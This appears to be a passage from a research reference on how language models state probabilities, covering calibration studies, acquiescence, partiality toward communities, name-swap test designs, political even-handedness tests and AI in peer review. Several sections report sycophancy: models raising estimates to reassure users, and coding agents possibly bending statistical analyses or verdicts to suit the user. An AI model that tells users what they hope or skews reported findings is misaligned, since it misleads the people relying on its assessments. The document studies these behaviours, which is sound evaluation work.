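The Brazilian bill shows the danger of relying on past patterns. Its supporters had repeatedly scheduled votes that never took place, and Opus predicted that this would continue. But Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and had a strong reason to pass the bill first. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. A second run found it but still gave the bill only a 35% chance. In another post, FutureSearch calls this a common error of Opus 4.6 agents, which predict too often that past patterns will continue. Using base rates too mechanically to correct a model can lead to the same error.

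These cases show that a model whose probabilities are slightly too high on average can still give one that is far too low on a particular question. Schwarz chose most of them to illustrate low probabilities, so they can't establish whether Opus 4.6's probabilities are more often too high or too low.

### Possible causes and how to test them

A probability that is too high could have several causes, and each calls for a different experiment:

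| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| The question names one hypothesis but not its rivals | Ask about the claim with and without a list of its rivals | Only indirectly |
| One side supplied the evidence | Supply the supporters' case, the critics' case, both or neither | Not directly |
| Answers retreat towards 50% | Compare likely and unlikely claims with known answers | Yes, mostly on older models |
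| A vivid scenario makes the claim seem likelier | Add a detailed story to the prompt without changing the claim | Not directly |
| The answer is meant to reassure or agree | Vary the audience and what the user hopes is true | Informally, on an old model |

A model may give an explanation too high a probability when the prompt doesn't name its rivals. Suppose exactly one of five explanations is the main cause of a fall in school test scores. A model that considers them one at a time might give each 40% and its negation 60%. All five pairs pass the negation check, yet the probabilities of the five explanations add up to 200%. Asking about each explanation in a separate conversation reveals the excess, but not which answers are too high. Asking again with all five listed in the prompt then shows whether leaving out the rivals caused the excess.

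The closest existing result comes from Li, He and Li's test with three labels, only one of them right. The probabilities given to the three labels added up to about 103% for Qwen3.8-27B and 114% for Jev. Those totals are only modestly above 100%, but the list of labels was short and complete. A scientific dispute may have rival explanations that nobody has thought of yet, so a real test should list "some other explanation" as an option.

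FutureSearch's better agent provides another hint that considering alternatives improves forecasts. Alternative perspectives were among the three most prominent features in 20% of its explanations, compared with 5% of Opus 4.6's. Reasons the forecast might be wrong were among the top three in 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of Opus 4.6's. But this doesn't show that considering alternatives made the forecasts better, because FutureSearch designed the structure of its agent's explanations and a language model ranked the features.

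A model that reads only the supporters' case for a claim may reasonably give the claim a higher probability, because the case may be good. But the model should allow for the fact that somebody selected the evidence. Half of the prompts should therefore mention that the claim's supporters chose the material. If this makes no difference to the answers, the model isn't allowing for the selection.

An agent can also create the imbalance itself. In the peso forecast, Opus 4.6 wrote seven sourced paragraphs on why the currency would fall and only one bullet point on how an election might reverse the trend. The election did reverse it. The BTF-2 comparison shows that calibration can depend on who gathers the evidence, but nobody deliberately made its summaries one-sided.

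A retreat towards 50% would raise the probabilities of unlikely claims and lower those of likely ones, whereas a general upward bias would raise both. If three claims should get 10%, 50% and 90%, a retreat that halves their log-odds gives 25%, 50% and 75%, while a bias that adds 1.10 to their log-odds gives 25%, 75% and 96%. Both turn 10% into 25%, so the test has to include likely claims as well as fringe ones. The negation check can't detect the retreat, because when a claim moves from 10% to 25%, its negation moves from 90% to 75%, and the two still add up to 100%.

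With enough resolved questions, one can estimate both effects by fitting this equation:

log-odds of the event = a × (stated log-odds) + b

In the example, the retreat gives a = 2 and b = 0, and the upward bias gives a = 1 and b = −1.10. Statisticians call this fitting method Platt scaling, and the fitted equation can also correct later answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, discusses the method in an appendix on how language models hedge their forecasts.

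The best controlled evidence comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across the question sets, the models were 88% confident in their answers on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but, apart from Llama 3.1 8B, underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

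Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test that varies only how hard the question is. The model is given a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the correct probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2% when it should have been 9.6%. For 20 years it was 80.5% when it should have been 92.0%. The models' average therefore rose by only 46 points between the two margins, when it should have risen by 82.

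The models that reason at length before answering did much better. Their confidence over the whole test averaged 53.5%, almost the same as the true average of 54.2%. The other models averaged 66.5%, when the true average was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8%, and its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

Michael and colleagues point out that this pattern will appear whenever confidence tracks accuracy only roughly. When a task gets harder, such confidence falls less than accuracy does, so the pattern doesn't require a deliberate preference for moderate answers.

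Another of their tests is closer to reviewing a claim, because the models gave the probability that a supplied answer was correct instead of answering the question themselves. About 52% of the answers were true and the rest were deliberate fabrications, and the models' average probability was too high. Acquiescence or a failure to spot the fabrications could explain the excess, and testing the negations of the same answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

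The strike forecast suggests that dramatic language can raise a probability, but vividness can also lower one. In FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, an Opus 4.6 agent estimated a 15% chance of at least one US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela before the end of 2025. Its reasons included Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, which would matter a great deal in a long air campaign, but a single drone strike would have been enough for a "yes". Liptay and colleagues report the same kind of error in their audit. The agent considers the most extreme version of an event, shows that it is unlikely, and then gives the milder versions too low a probability as well. Neither example comes from an experiment that varied the vividness, so the usual direction of the effect is unknown.

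In a small informal experiment, GPT-4o estimated the chance that researchers would solve AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before 2040. The prompt described the audience as either a researcher or a policy-maker, and half of the versions also said the model was trying to reassure that person. The experimenter ran each version eight times in separate conversations. Reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30% (apparently percentage points) for both audiences. When the experimenter repeated the question within one conversation, the reassuring estimates fell and the others rose.

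The result is suggestive at best. GPT-4o is an old model, and it was more or less told to be optimistic, so it may only have followed instructions. The experiment can't show whether a model reassures people without being told to, or which estimate was closer to the truth. A better test would mention only that the user hopes the claim is true, or hopes it is false, and compare both answers with the answer to a neutral prompt. The model is agreeing with people if the hopeful user gets a higher number and the fearful one a lower number, and reassuring them if both get a more comforting number than a neutral user does.

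### How Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok rated a fringe claim

Few studies have tested commercial models directly on fringe science. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, had more than 25 model versions rate three statements from 0 ("completely unreliable") to 100 ("fully supported by scientific consensus"). The main statement follows Frank Salter, who argues that ethnic groups have genetic interests. It extends accepted ideas about helping relatives to whole populations and concludes that migration creates evolutionary pressure to keep populations distinct. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects that conclusion.

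The other two statements were controls. All the models gave a textbook description of natural selection 95 to 100 on average, and a claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise 0 to 5. On the main statement they differed widely. These are some of the average scores from November 2025, when the researchers reached the models through the programming interface (API) instead of the public website:

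| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 |

Scarso and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that Grok's Fast versions scored the claim two to five times as high as every other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave it 45, and Grok's reasoning versions gave it 50 to 54. Grok 4.1 Fast still clearly stands out, and weaker knowledge of basic biology can't be the reason, since it rated both controls correctly.

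The scores also depended on whether the question was asked on the public website or through the API. On the website, Grok 4's scores ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025. About two weeks later they had settled at around 71, with no official announcement, while its average through the API stayed at 24.8. The Fast versions scored 70 to 75 through the API, so the website may have begun sending questions to one of them. By February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website but still averaged 75 through the API.

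Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 runs on the website but answered 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs through the API. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response and regret that the next versions stopped refusing. The prompt required a single number without explanation, so a model could object to the statement's framing only by refusing. In an ordinary conversation, explaining which parts of the statement biologists accept and which they reject would be more useful than refusing.

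These scores are not stated probabilities, and the main statement has no agreed correct score. It combines accepted ideas with rejected ones, so a score of 35 may mean that about a third of it has scientific support. A probability for the whole statement should be no higher than that of its least likely part. Rating each sentence separately would have shown which parts raised the score. The study also used only one fringe claim, which was politically charged, so its results could reflect either a tendency to overrate fringe science in general or partiality towards a group. It does provide strong evidence that a model's answer about such a claim can change with the version, the interface and the date.

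### Is inflation general?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that models assign too high a probability to contested claims. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 15 frontier models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. A model's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that its probabilities are reliable.

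The newest models err in different directions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language technology and had each propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Other AI agents then carried out nearly all of the 415 experiments. On average, the probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low.

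Each model was forecasting experiments it had proposed itself, so this doesn't establish that Claude is cautious and GPT is overconfident. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter thresholds. The four models whose probabilities were too high had proposed experiments that passed only 20% to 38% of the time, while the two Claude models' experiments passed 48% and 55% of the time. The results would look much the same if all six models had given probabilities around 40% or 45%. Every model also forecast the others' experiments, and Kanke has published the data, so somebody could check whether Claude's probabilities are too high for the experiments that GPT-6 Astra proposed.

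The best-supported cause of inflation so far is that models tend to state probabilities too close to 50%. Inflation would then depend on the question as well as on the model and the prompt. The same model would tend to give too high a probability to a contested claim that is probably false and too low a probability to one that is probably true. This suggests that a stated 30% is too high for a theory that most specialists reject, but only if they are right that such theories rarely succeed, which may be exactly what the dispute is about.

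## Testing with questions that flatter or embarrass a community

A model's probabilities can be about right on average but too high for one group's claims and too low for another's. One way to test for this partiality is to ask about claims that would flatter a research community and claims that would embarrass it. The embarrassing questions need particular care because two errors can cancel out and make the answer look sound.

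### A matched pair

A flattering claim raises a community's standing if it is true, and an unflattering claim lowers it. A matched pair has one of each about the same piece of work. Take *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress whose authors published a timeline forecast to support it. A tester could ask for the probability of each of these claims:

- If five independent statisticians audited the timeline forecast, at least four would call its method sound.
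- If five independent statisticians audited the timeline forecast, at least four would say its method has serious flaws.

The claims can't both be true, but both can be false, because the statisticians may be divided. So each might deserve a low probability, such as 20%.

Informed people disagree about the AI 2027 forecast. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, dynomight recalls that readers cheered when the scenario came out and booed when a detailed critique of its modelling appeared. The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and took it as support for his view that such work needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling". In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi rejects that conclusion and argues that sharing probability estimates and the reasons for them is useful. A model trained on this debate has learned from confident statements on both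 sides.

The test also needs some unflattering claims that turned out to be true. Otherwise, a model that dismisses every criticism of the community could look accurate. One such claim is that the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result from its LEAP survey of AI experts. Its report first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, as titotal explains in a post on the error.

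These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The right answer to the survey question is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

The institute corrected the wording but said the mistake did not greatly affect its findings. The claim "The report misdescribed its survey question" is therefore true but unflattering, and a model that can see both texts should give it a very high probability. The claim "The mistake undermines the report's main findings" is still disputed.

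### Where partiality comes from

A model may favour a community because of the texts it learned from, its developer's ties, or what it infers about the user.

A community that writes a lot about its own work supplies much of what a model learns about that work. Some evidence suggests that models favour whatever is already prominent. Infobae's *Por qué los chatbots tienden a recomendar siempre a los mismos expertos* (2026) reports on research led by Lisette Espín-Noboa, in which six open-weight models were asked to name physics experts. The models favoured men, senior researchers, people in the United States and highly cited authors. Women make up 14% to 32% of the physicists in the reference data, depending on the subfield and period, and most of the models recommended an even lower share of women.

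Questions about places show a similar pattern. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an audit of 20.3 million ChatGPT queries, such as which country is safer or where people are smarter. ChatGPT tended to rank richer regions higher, which the researchers attribute partly to the amount of English-language text about them. Neither study tested schools of thought, but King and Worthington warn, according to Times Higher Education, that AI reviews may push science towards conventional and majority ideas. However, the majority view in the training text need not be the majority view among specialists. If a community's critics write more than its members do, the text may bias a model against that community.

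Developers matter too, as Finke and Casper's tests of own-company bias suggest, but their influence is often hard to separate from that of the training texts. Flash.gr's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα* reports on a study in which 19 models described 3,991 political figures and then rated the tone of their own descriptions. Western models were more often positive about people associated with human rights and liberal values, and Chinese models about those associated with state stability. But Chinese developers probably also train on more Chinese text, and the language of the question affected the tone too. Training texts are a less convincing explanation for the differences the study found between Grok and Gemini, since both developers are American and probably use much of the same web.

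A model can also use a prompt's wording, earlier messages or stored memories to infer what the user hopes to hear. A researcher who asks about "my paper" and a critic who asks why a field is so unreliable give different clues. The Unjournal's *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* describes a plan to compare ratings from a prompt that says "my paper" with those from one that asks for a report like a human reviewer's.

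To separate these sources, a tester can put the same questions to models from several developers. If all the models lean the same way, shared texts are a likelier cause than one company's ties. The tester can measure the user's influence by adding a sentence that says the user belongs to the community or opposes it. Giving the community an invented name keeps the model from using most of what it has learned about it, as long as the evidence doesn't reveal the real name.

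### How acquiescence and partiality can cancel out

A simple model shows why the unflattering question can be misleading. It is an illustration devised for this reference, and nobody has estimated its values for a real system:

stated log-odds = warranted log-odds + acquiescence ± partiality

The warranted log-odds are those the evidence supports. Acquiescence raises the model's stated probability for any claim. Partiality towards the community raises it for flattering claims and lowers it for unflattering ones.

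Suppose both claims deserve 20%, acquiescence is 0.8 and favourable partiality is 0.6:

| | Flattering claim | Unflattering claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted log-odds | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Acquiescence | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Partiality | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Stated log-odds | +0.01 | −1.19 |
| Stated probability | 50% | 23% |

The model gives the flattering claim a 50% probability, which is 30 percentage points too high. It gives the unflattering claim 23%, only three points from the right answer, although both errors are just as large as before. Someone who asked only the unflattering question would conclude that the model was nearly unbiased.

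How well the errors cancel depends on their sizes. If partiality were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the model would give the unflattering claim 14%, and would seem to underrate criticism of the community. If the model were biased against the community by 0.6, it would give the flattering claim 23% and the unflattering one 50%.

If both claims deserve the same probability, the partiality is half the difference between their stated log-odds, which here is (0.01 + 1.19)/2, or 0.6. In practice, nobody knows whether they do, so a gap between the answers may reflect the evidence rather than partiality.

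Correcting the answers with the negation doesn't solve the problem either, because that removes only the acquiescence. The flattering claim would still get 31%.

### What a high answer to an unflattering question can mean

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the claim that the forecast has serious flaws. It is tempting to treat this like testimony against one's own interest, and to reason that if even a model friendly to this community says so, the criticism must be strong. That works only if the model really does favour the community and doesn't also tend to agree with whatever claim it gets. There are at least four explanations for the 60%:

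- The model acquiesces strongly.
- Its developer tried to remove a bias towards the community and went too far.
- The model learned from texts by the community's critics.
- The forecast probably does have serious flaws.

To tell these apart, the tester can give the model the same evidence under the community's real name and under the name of a comparable community, asking each time for the probability of the claim and the probability of its negation. The table shows the additive model's predictions. In the first two rows, the evidence justifies a probability of only 20% for the claim, and a single error accounts for all of the excess above that.

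| Cause of the 60% | Real name, claim | Real name, negation | Other name, claim | Other name, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 60% | 96% | 60% | 96% |
| Hostile texts or over-correction | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| True criticism | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Acquiescence makes the probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to far more than 100%, whichever name the prompt uses. Partiality against the community leaves the totals at 100%, but the answers change with the name. If the criticism is right, the totals are 100% and the name makes no difference. Real results will usually mix these patterns. The method also assumes that acquiescence affects both wordings equally, but Li, He and Li found that this is not always true.

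The test also doesn't show whether a model interprets the evidence correctly. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from its integrity, which means that only the evidence shapes its conclusion. A model with perfect integrity could misinterpret the forecast in the same way under both names, and its answers would then match the last row even though the criticism was wrong.

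Hostile texts and over-correction produce the same pattern, so another experiment is needed to separate them. Experimenters could invent a community and vary whether the prompt says that the model's developer funds it. There are no hostile texts about an invented community, so if the funding made the model harsher, over-correction would be the likelier explanation. Comparing models from different developers would also help, since hostile texts should affect most of them.

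### How to swap the names

Audits of author names and affiliations are a good template. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), GPT-4o-mini received the same manuscript with 40 invented author names, four institutions and ten academic fields. Each combination ran 50 times in separate sessions under each of five prompts. Another 500 runs per prompt gave no author details, for a total of 402,500 responses. The runs without names can show whether one name raises the answer or the other lowers it.

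The details should fit together, because an odd combination may be a clue that this is a test. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), an audit of nine older models including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, paired each affiliation with male and female names typical of its country.

It is harder to change the community a forecast is attributed to than to change the author's name, because the vocabulary, citations and topic can all reveal who wrote it. A model may also recognise a famous text whatever name is on it. A short summary in neutral language reduces these risks. Newly written evidence about an invented forecast reduces them further, but the test is less informative about how the model treats the real dispute.

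A model can give different probabilities for the same forecast under two communities' names without being biased. If one community's past forecasts came true twice as often as the other's, its name is evidence about the new forecast. The prompt should therefore give both communities the same track record and say that this record replaces any other information about them, though a model may not fully follow that instruction.

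### Why one striking answer settles nothing

Every explanation in the table predicts the 60% in the example, as the first column shows, so we can't use that figure alone to choose between them.

Random variation adds to the problem. Under the original assumptions, the model gives the unflattering claim 23% with the favoured community's name and 36% with a name towards which it is neutral, a gap of 13 points. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, about what Yamin and colleagues found for GPT-5, the difference between one answer for each name has a standard deviation of 14 points. Averaging 20 answers for each name reduces this to about 3 points. Even then, the result applies to only one claim, and showing that a model favours a community requires many. People are also more likely to publish answers that surprise them.

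No study seems to have run the crossed test on a research community. People have used Claude and other models to review contested work, but without the comparisons needed to measure partiality.

One example is the Claude Opus 5.5 review that Musgrave commissioned of King and Worthington's paper. The paper's conclusion flatters AI in general and Claude in particular, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the winning reviews, but Opus 5.5 judged that the paper overstated its results. When Musgrave tried King and Worthington's own prompt, the report was better but still recommended major revisions. These reviews don't establish that Opus 5.5 is impartial, which Musgrave was not trying to test. Opus 5.5 is strict with most papers, and Musgrave already thought that this one overclaimed, so his prompt might have revealed his opinion. A fair comparison would give Opus 5.5 an equally good paper that concludes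 that humans review better.

Unsafe Science's *Using AI to Reveal Bad, Biased, and Bullshit Published Scholarship* describes another case, in which critics of research on microaggressions (small everyday slights against members of minorities) asked Claude to assess that literature. Claude's criticisms could all be correct. Testing whether the critics' views influenced them would require a supporter of the research to ask for the same assessment, and the critics to ask about a literature they trust.

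An informal test on a discussion forum came a little closer to a proper design, because it used several models. A user took three posts that the forum's moderators had rejected and asked a selection of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a critical scientific analysis. The models mostly rated the posts' scientific validity as low, but one post got a milder verdict, and Claude accepted its components but rejected the leap to its conclusion. The user thought the results were fairly reasonable. The test included no accepted posts for comparison, and the models might have been just as harsh about those.

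### Do models favour effective altruism?

The nearest thing to evidence about a particular community concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In an informal experiment in May 2026, one person asked seven models, in ten configurations, where they would give money and which jobs are morally best. The experimenter scored each answer from 0, for no explicit influence from effective altruism, to 3, for naming it as the right framework.

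On money, five of the ten answers followed the movement's principles, and two more drew on its concepts or organisations. On jobs, seven followed its principles and the other three drew on its work. The averages by developer are:

| Models | Money | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (two settings) and GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 (three settings) | 1.0 | 2.7 |
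| Grok 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Claude and Gemini both averaged 1.8 across the two questions. If the effect came mainly from staff at one company who belong to the movement, one would expect a clearer difference between companies. The experimenter thinks it is more likely that the movement's answers to these broad questions have become common sense. Another possibility is that few people outside the movement write about where to give money without already having a cause in mind, so the movement's texts make up most of what a model learns about that question.

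The experimenter later added that the results depended more on the prompt than it first seemed. One reason was that a relative outside the movement repeated the test, asking about money in her own words and using the free versions of the models. Claude scored 2, ChatGPT 1 and Gemini 0. Both the models and the wording had changed, so the repeat can't show which mattered. Another person told Gemini about taking a child to hospital and wanting to help less fortunate parents, and its answer contained nothing resembling effective altruism.

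Personal settings could also have affected the answers, because some models can read a user's standing instructions even in private mode. Someone else repeated the money question through a service that bypasses those settings and saw the same general pattern. The original tendency is probably real for abstract questions about doing good, but it may not hold for requests worded the way most people ask for help.

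The experiment also measures whether a model agrees with a community's advice, not whether it favours the community's claims. A model could recommend malaria nets because the evidence for them is good, and still judge an effective altruist's forecast harshly. To test for partiality, one could show the model the same charity evaluation, attributed once to an organisation in the movement and once to a similar one outside it, and ask each time how likely the evaluation is to be right.

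### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

The best-developed test with matched prompts is about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposing political positions, so one prompt might ask for a persuasive case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether they were equally helpful and had similar depth and evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.

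Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The grader also recorded how often each model acknowledged opposing views, and these rates varied much more. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

The comparison between companies needs caution because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The company also had a commercial reason to want a good result, because it published the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025).

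A Claude model might favor Claude when grading it, so Anthropic also tried other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness decisions, while people agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The 92% figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two graders who each pass nine pairs in ten would agree 82% of the time by chance.

The graders also applied the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a sample of 250 prompts, their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so Llama's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

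A critic objected that even-handed help doesn't show which side a model favours when it has to choose. The critic had separately asked several models 2,500 political questions and scored their answers on a scale where 0.5 was the centre and higher numbers were further left. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.646, Grok 4 0.655 and GPT-4.1 0.745. The critic also thought Anthropic's prompts were tidier than what real users write. The first objection seems right to me, although a centrist position is no more likely than any other to be correct on a question of fact.

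The additive model suggests that comparing the two sides cancels out acquiescence. This helps in measuring partiality, but it means that a high even-handedness score can't rule out acquiescence. A model that readily argues for whatever position the prompt names will write two equally strong essays and score well. Equal treatment can also mislead the reader, for example when the evidence supports a 90% probability that a forecast is flawed but the assessment makes the case for its soundness look just as strong.

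### Do coding agents bend statistical analyses to please?

Some reviewers now use coding agents to reanalyse a paper's data, so partiality could affect the analysis as well as the stated probability. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford technical report by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), examines sycophancy in statistical analysis. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting one that gives the desired result.

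Agents can already do much of the technical work. Andy Hall, who co-wrote the report, told Grossmann in an interview for the Niskanen Center that he had used Claude Code to extend his study of voting by mail in an hour. He compared the results with those of a researcher who had done the extension by hand, and found the agent competent at carrying out the research.

A competent analysis can still come with a biased conclusion. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a later paper on statistical reports, separates factual sycophancy, where the reported findings change to suit the user, from tonal sycophancy, where only their description changes.

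Alizadeh and colleagues examined both the numbers that agents produce and how faithfully the agents describe the evidence. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the same survey data 20 times. Vaughan (2026), in *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, gives the paper's title as *Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable*, which suggests that the agents' estimates were more dependable than their interpretations.

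A name-swap test that uses coding agents should record the estimates, the written verdict and the stated probability separately, because someone who read only the estimates would miss a change in the verdict alone. If only the verdict changes with the community's name, an editor can still use the agent's estimates but should write the conclusion without its help.

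## Deciding which review work to give to a model

Journals and conferences have tried several ways to split review work between models and people. A model's mistakes generally do more harm the closer its task is to the final decision, because fewer people are left to notice them.

| Arrangement | Who can catch the model's mistake | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before submission | The author, and later the reviewers | The author wastes time or spoils a correct passage |
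| Feedback to human reviewers | The reviewer, before anyone else sees it | The reviewer drops a good criticism or keeps a bad one |
| A labelled AI review beside human ones | Human reviewers, editors and, if they can reply, authors | The editor may give a false criticism some weight |
| An AI review that replaces human ones | Only the author, on appeal | The venue rejects a sound paper or publishes a flawed one |

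### Help for authors and reviewers

ICML 2026 offered eligible authors AI feedback on one paper before submission, usually returned within 24 hours, according to the development blog of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research. Authors can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes, and confidentiality is hardly a problem when they upload their own work, but they don't have to act on the feedback.

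Publishers also run automatic checks just after submission. Frontiers uses software that looks for manipulated images, plagiarism and suspicious references, which helps it filter out roughly 35% of submissions before an editor sees them. Springer Nature ran a tool on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025 to look for problems such as missing ethics declarations. An editor can confirm most of these problems quickly.

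The largest test of feedback to reviewers took place at ICLR 2025. An AI agent checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, complaints already addressed in the paper, and unprofessional language. It sent its suggestions privately to the reviewers, who were free to ignore them. Of those who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

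That 89% applies only to reviewers who chose to revise, and almost three quarters of the reviews stayed as they were. The evaluators judged how informative the reviews were, but a more informative review isn't necessarily more correct. Still, using a model this way carries little risk, because the person who receives a bad suggestion has usually just read the paper and can reject it.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

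*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote AAAI-26's 22,977 labelled AI reviews. A frontier model examined each submission's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and could search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

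The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Participants could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had seen, and 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews. Respondents judged the AI reviews useful in 53.9% of cases and not useful in 20.2%.

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews an average of 0.67 points higher than the human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also rated them higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered (by 0.61) and for suggesting improvements to the research design (by 0.49). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). Authors were more favourable than committee members. Responses were voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from the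 model, so the ratings measure respondents' opinions of the reviews rather than the reviews' accuracy.

Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. Because every paper received an AI review, there was no control group for measuring how many decisions would have been different without one.

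The timing left a gap in the safeguards. Senior committee members could use the AI review when deciding which papers went on to the second phase, but authors could reply only if their paper got that far. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase didn't see the AI review until they received the rejection, so they depended on someone on the committee to notice any false criticism in it.

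Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted error. It found 63.9% of the errors, while a single prompt without the stages found 42.9%. For errors about a paper's significance, the stage that checks significance found 53.2%, but the final review included 44.8%. An editor who runs such a system should therefore keep the notes from each stage.

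According to the Alignment journal, the medical journal *NEJM AI* tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers of clinical trials, but only for manuscripts that several editors already expected to accept. The models found statistical problems that some human reviewers had missed, and the editors questioned the models at length about those problems. Under these conditions, a false alarm was unlikely to get a paper rejected.

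### What happened when ICML let reviewers use models

Many reviewers use language models whether or not the venue provides one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the rules on such use matter at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions and had two policies. One banned all use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

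The authors of 16,877 papers were willing to accept either policy. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy:

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

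Only the difference in length is clearly more than chance. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviews also rated those written under the permissive policy 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length removed about half of that difference. A second comparison used 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points.

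Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use, such as having the model identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. The true rates could be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the organisers had caught and attracted a large share of reviewers who had won awards for good work.

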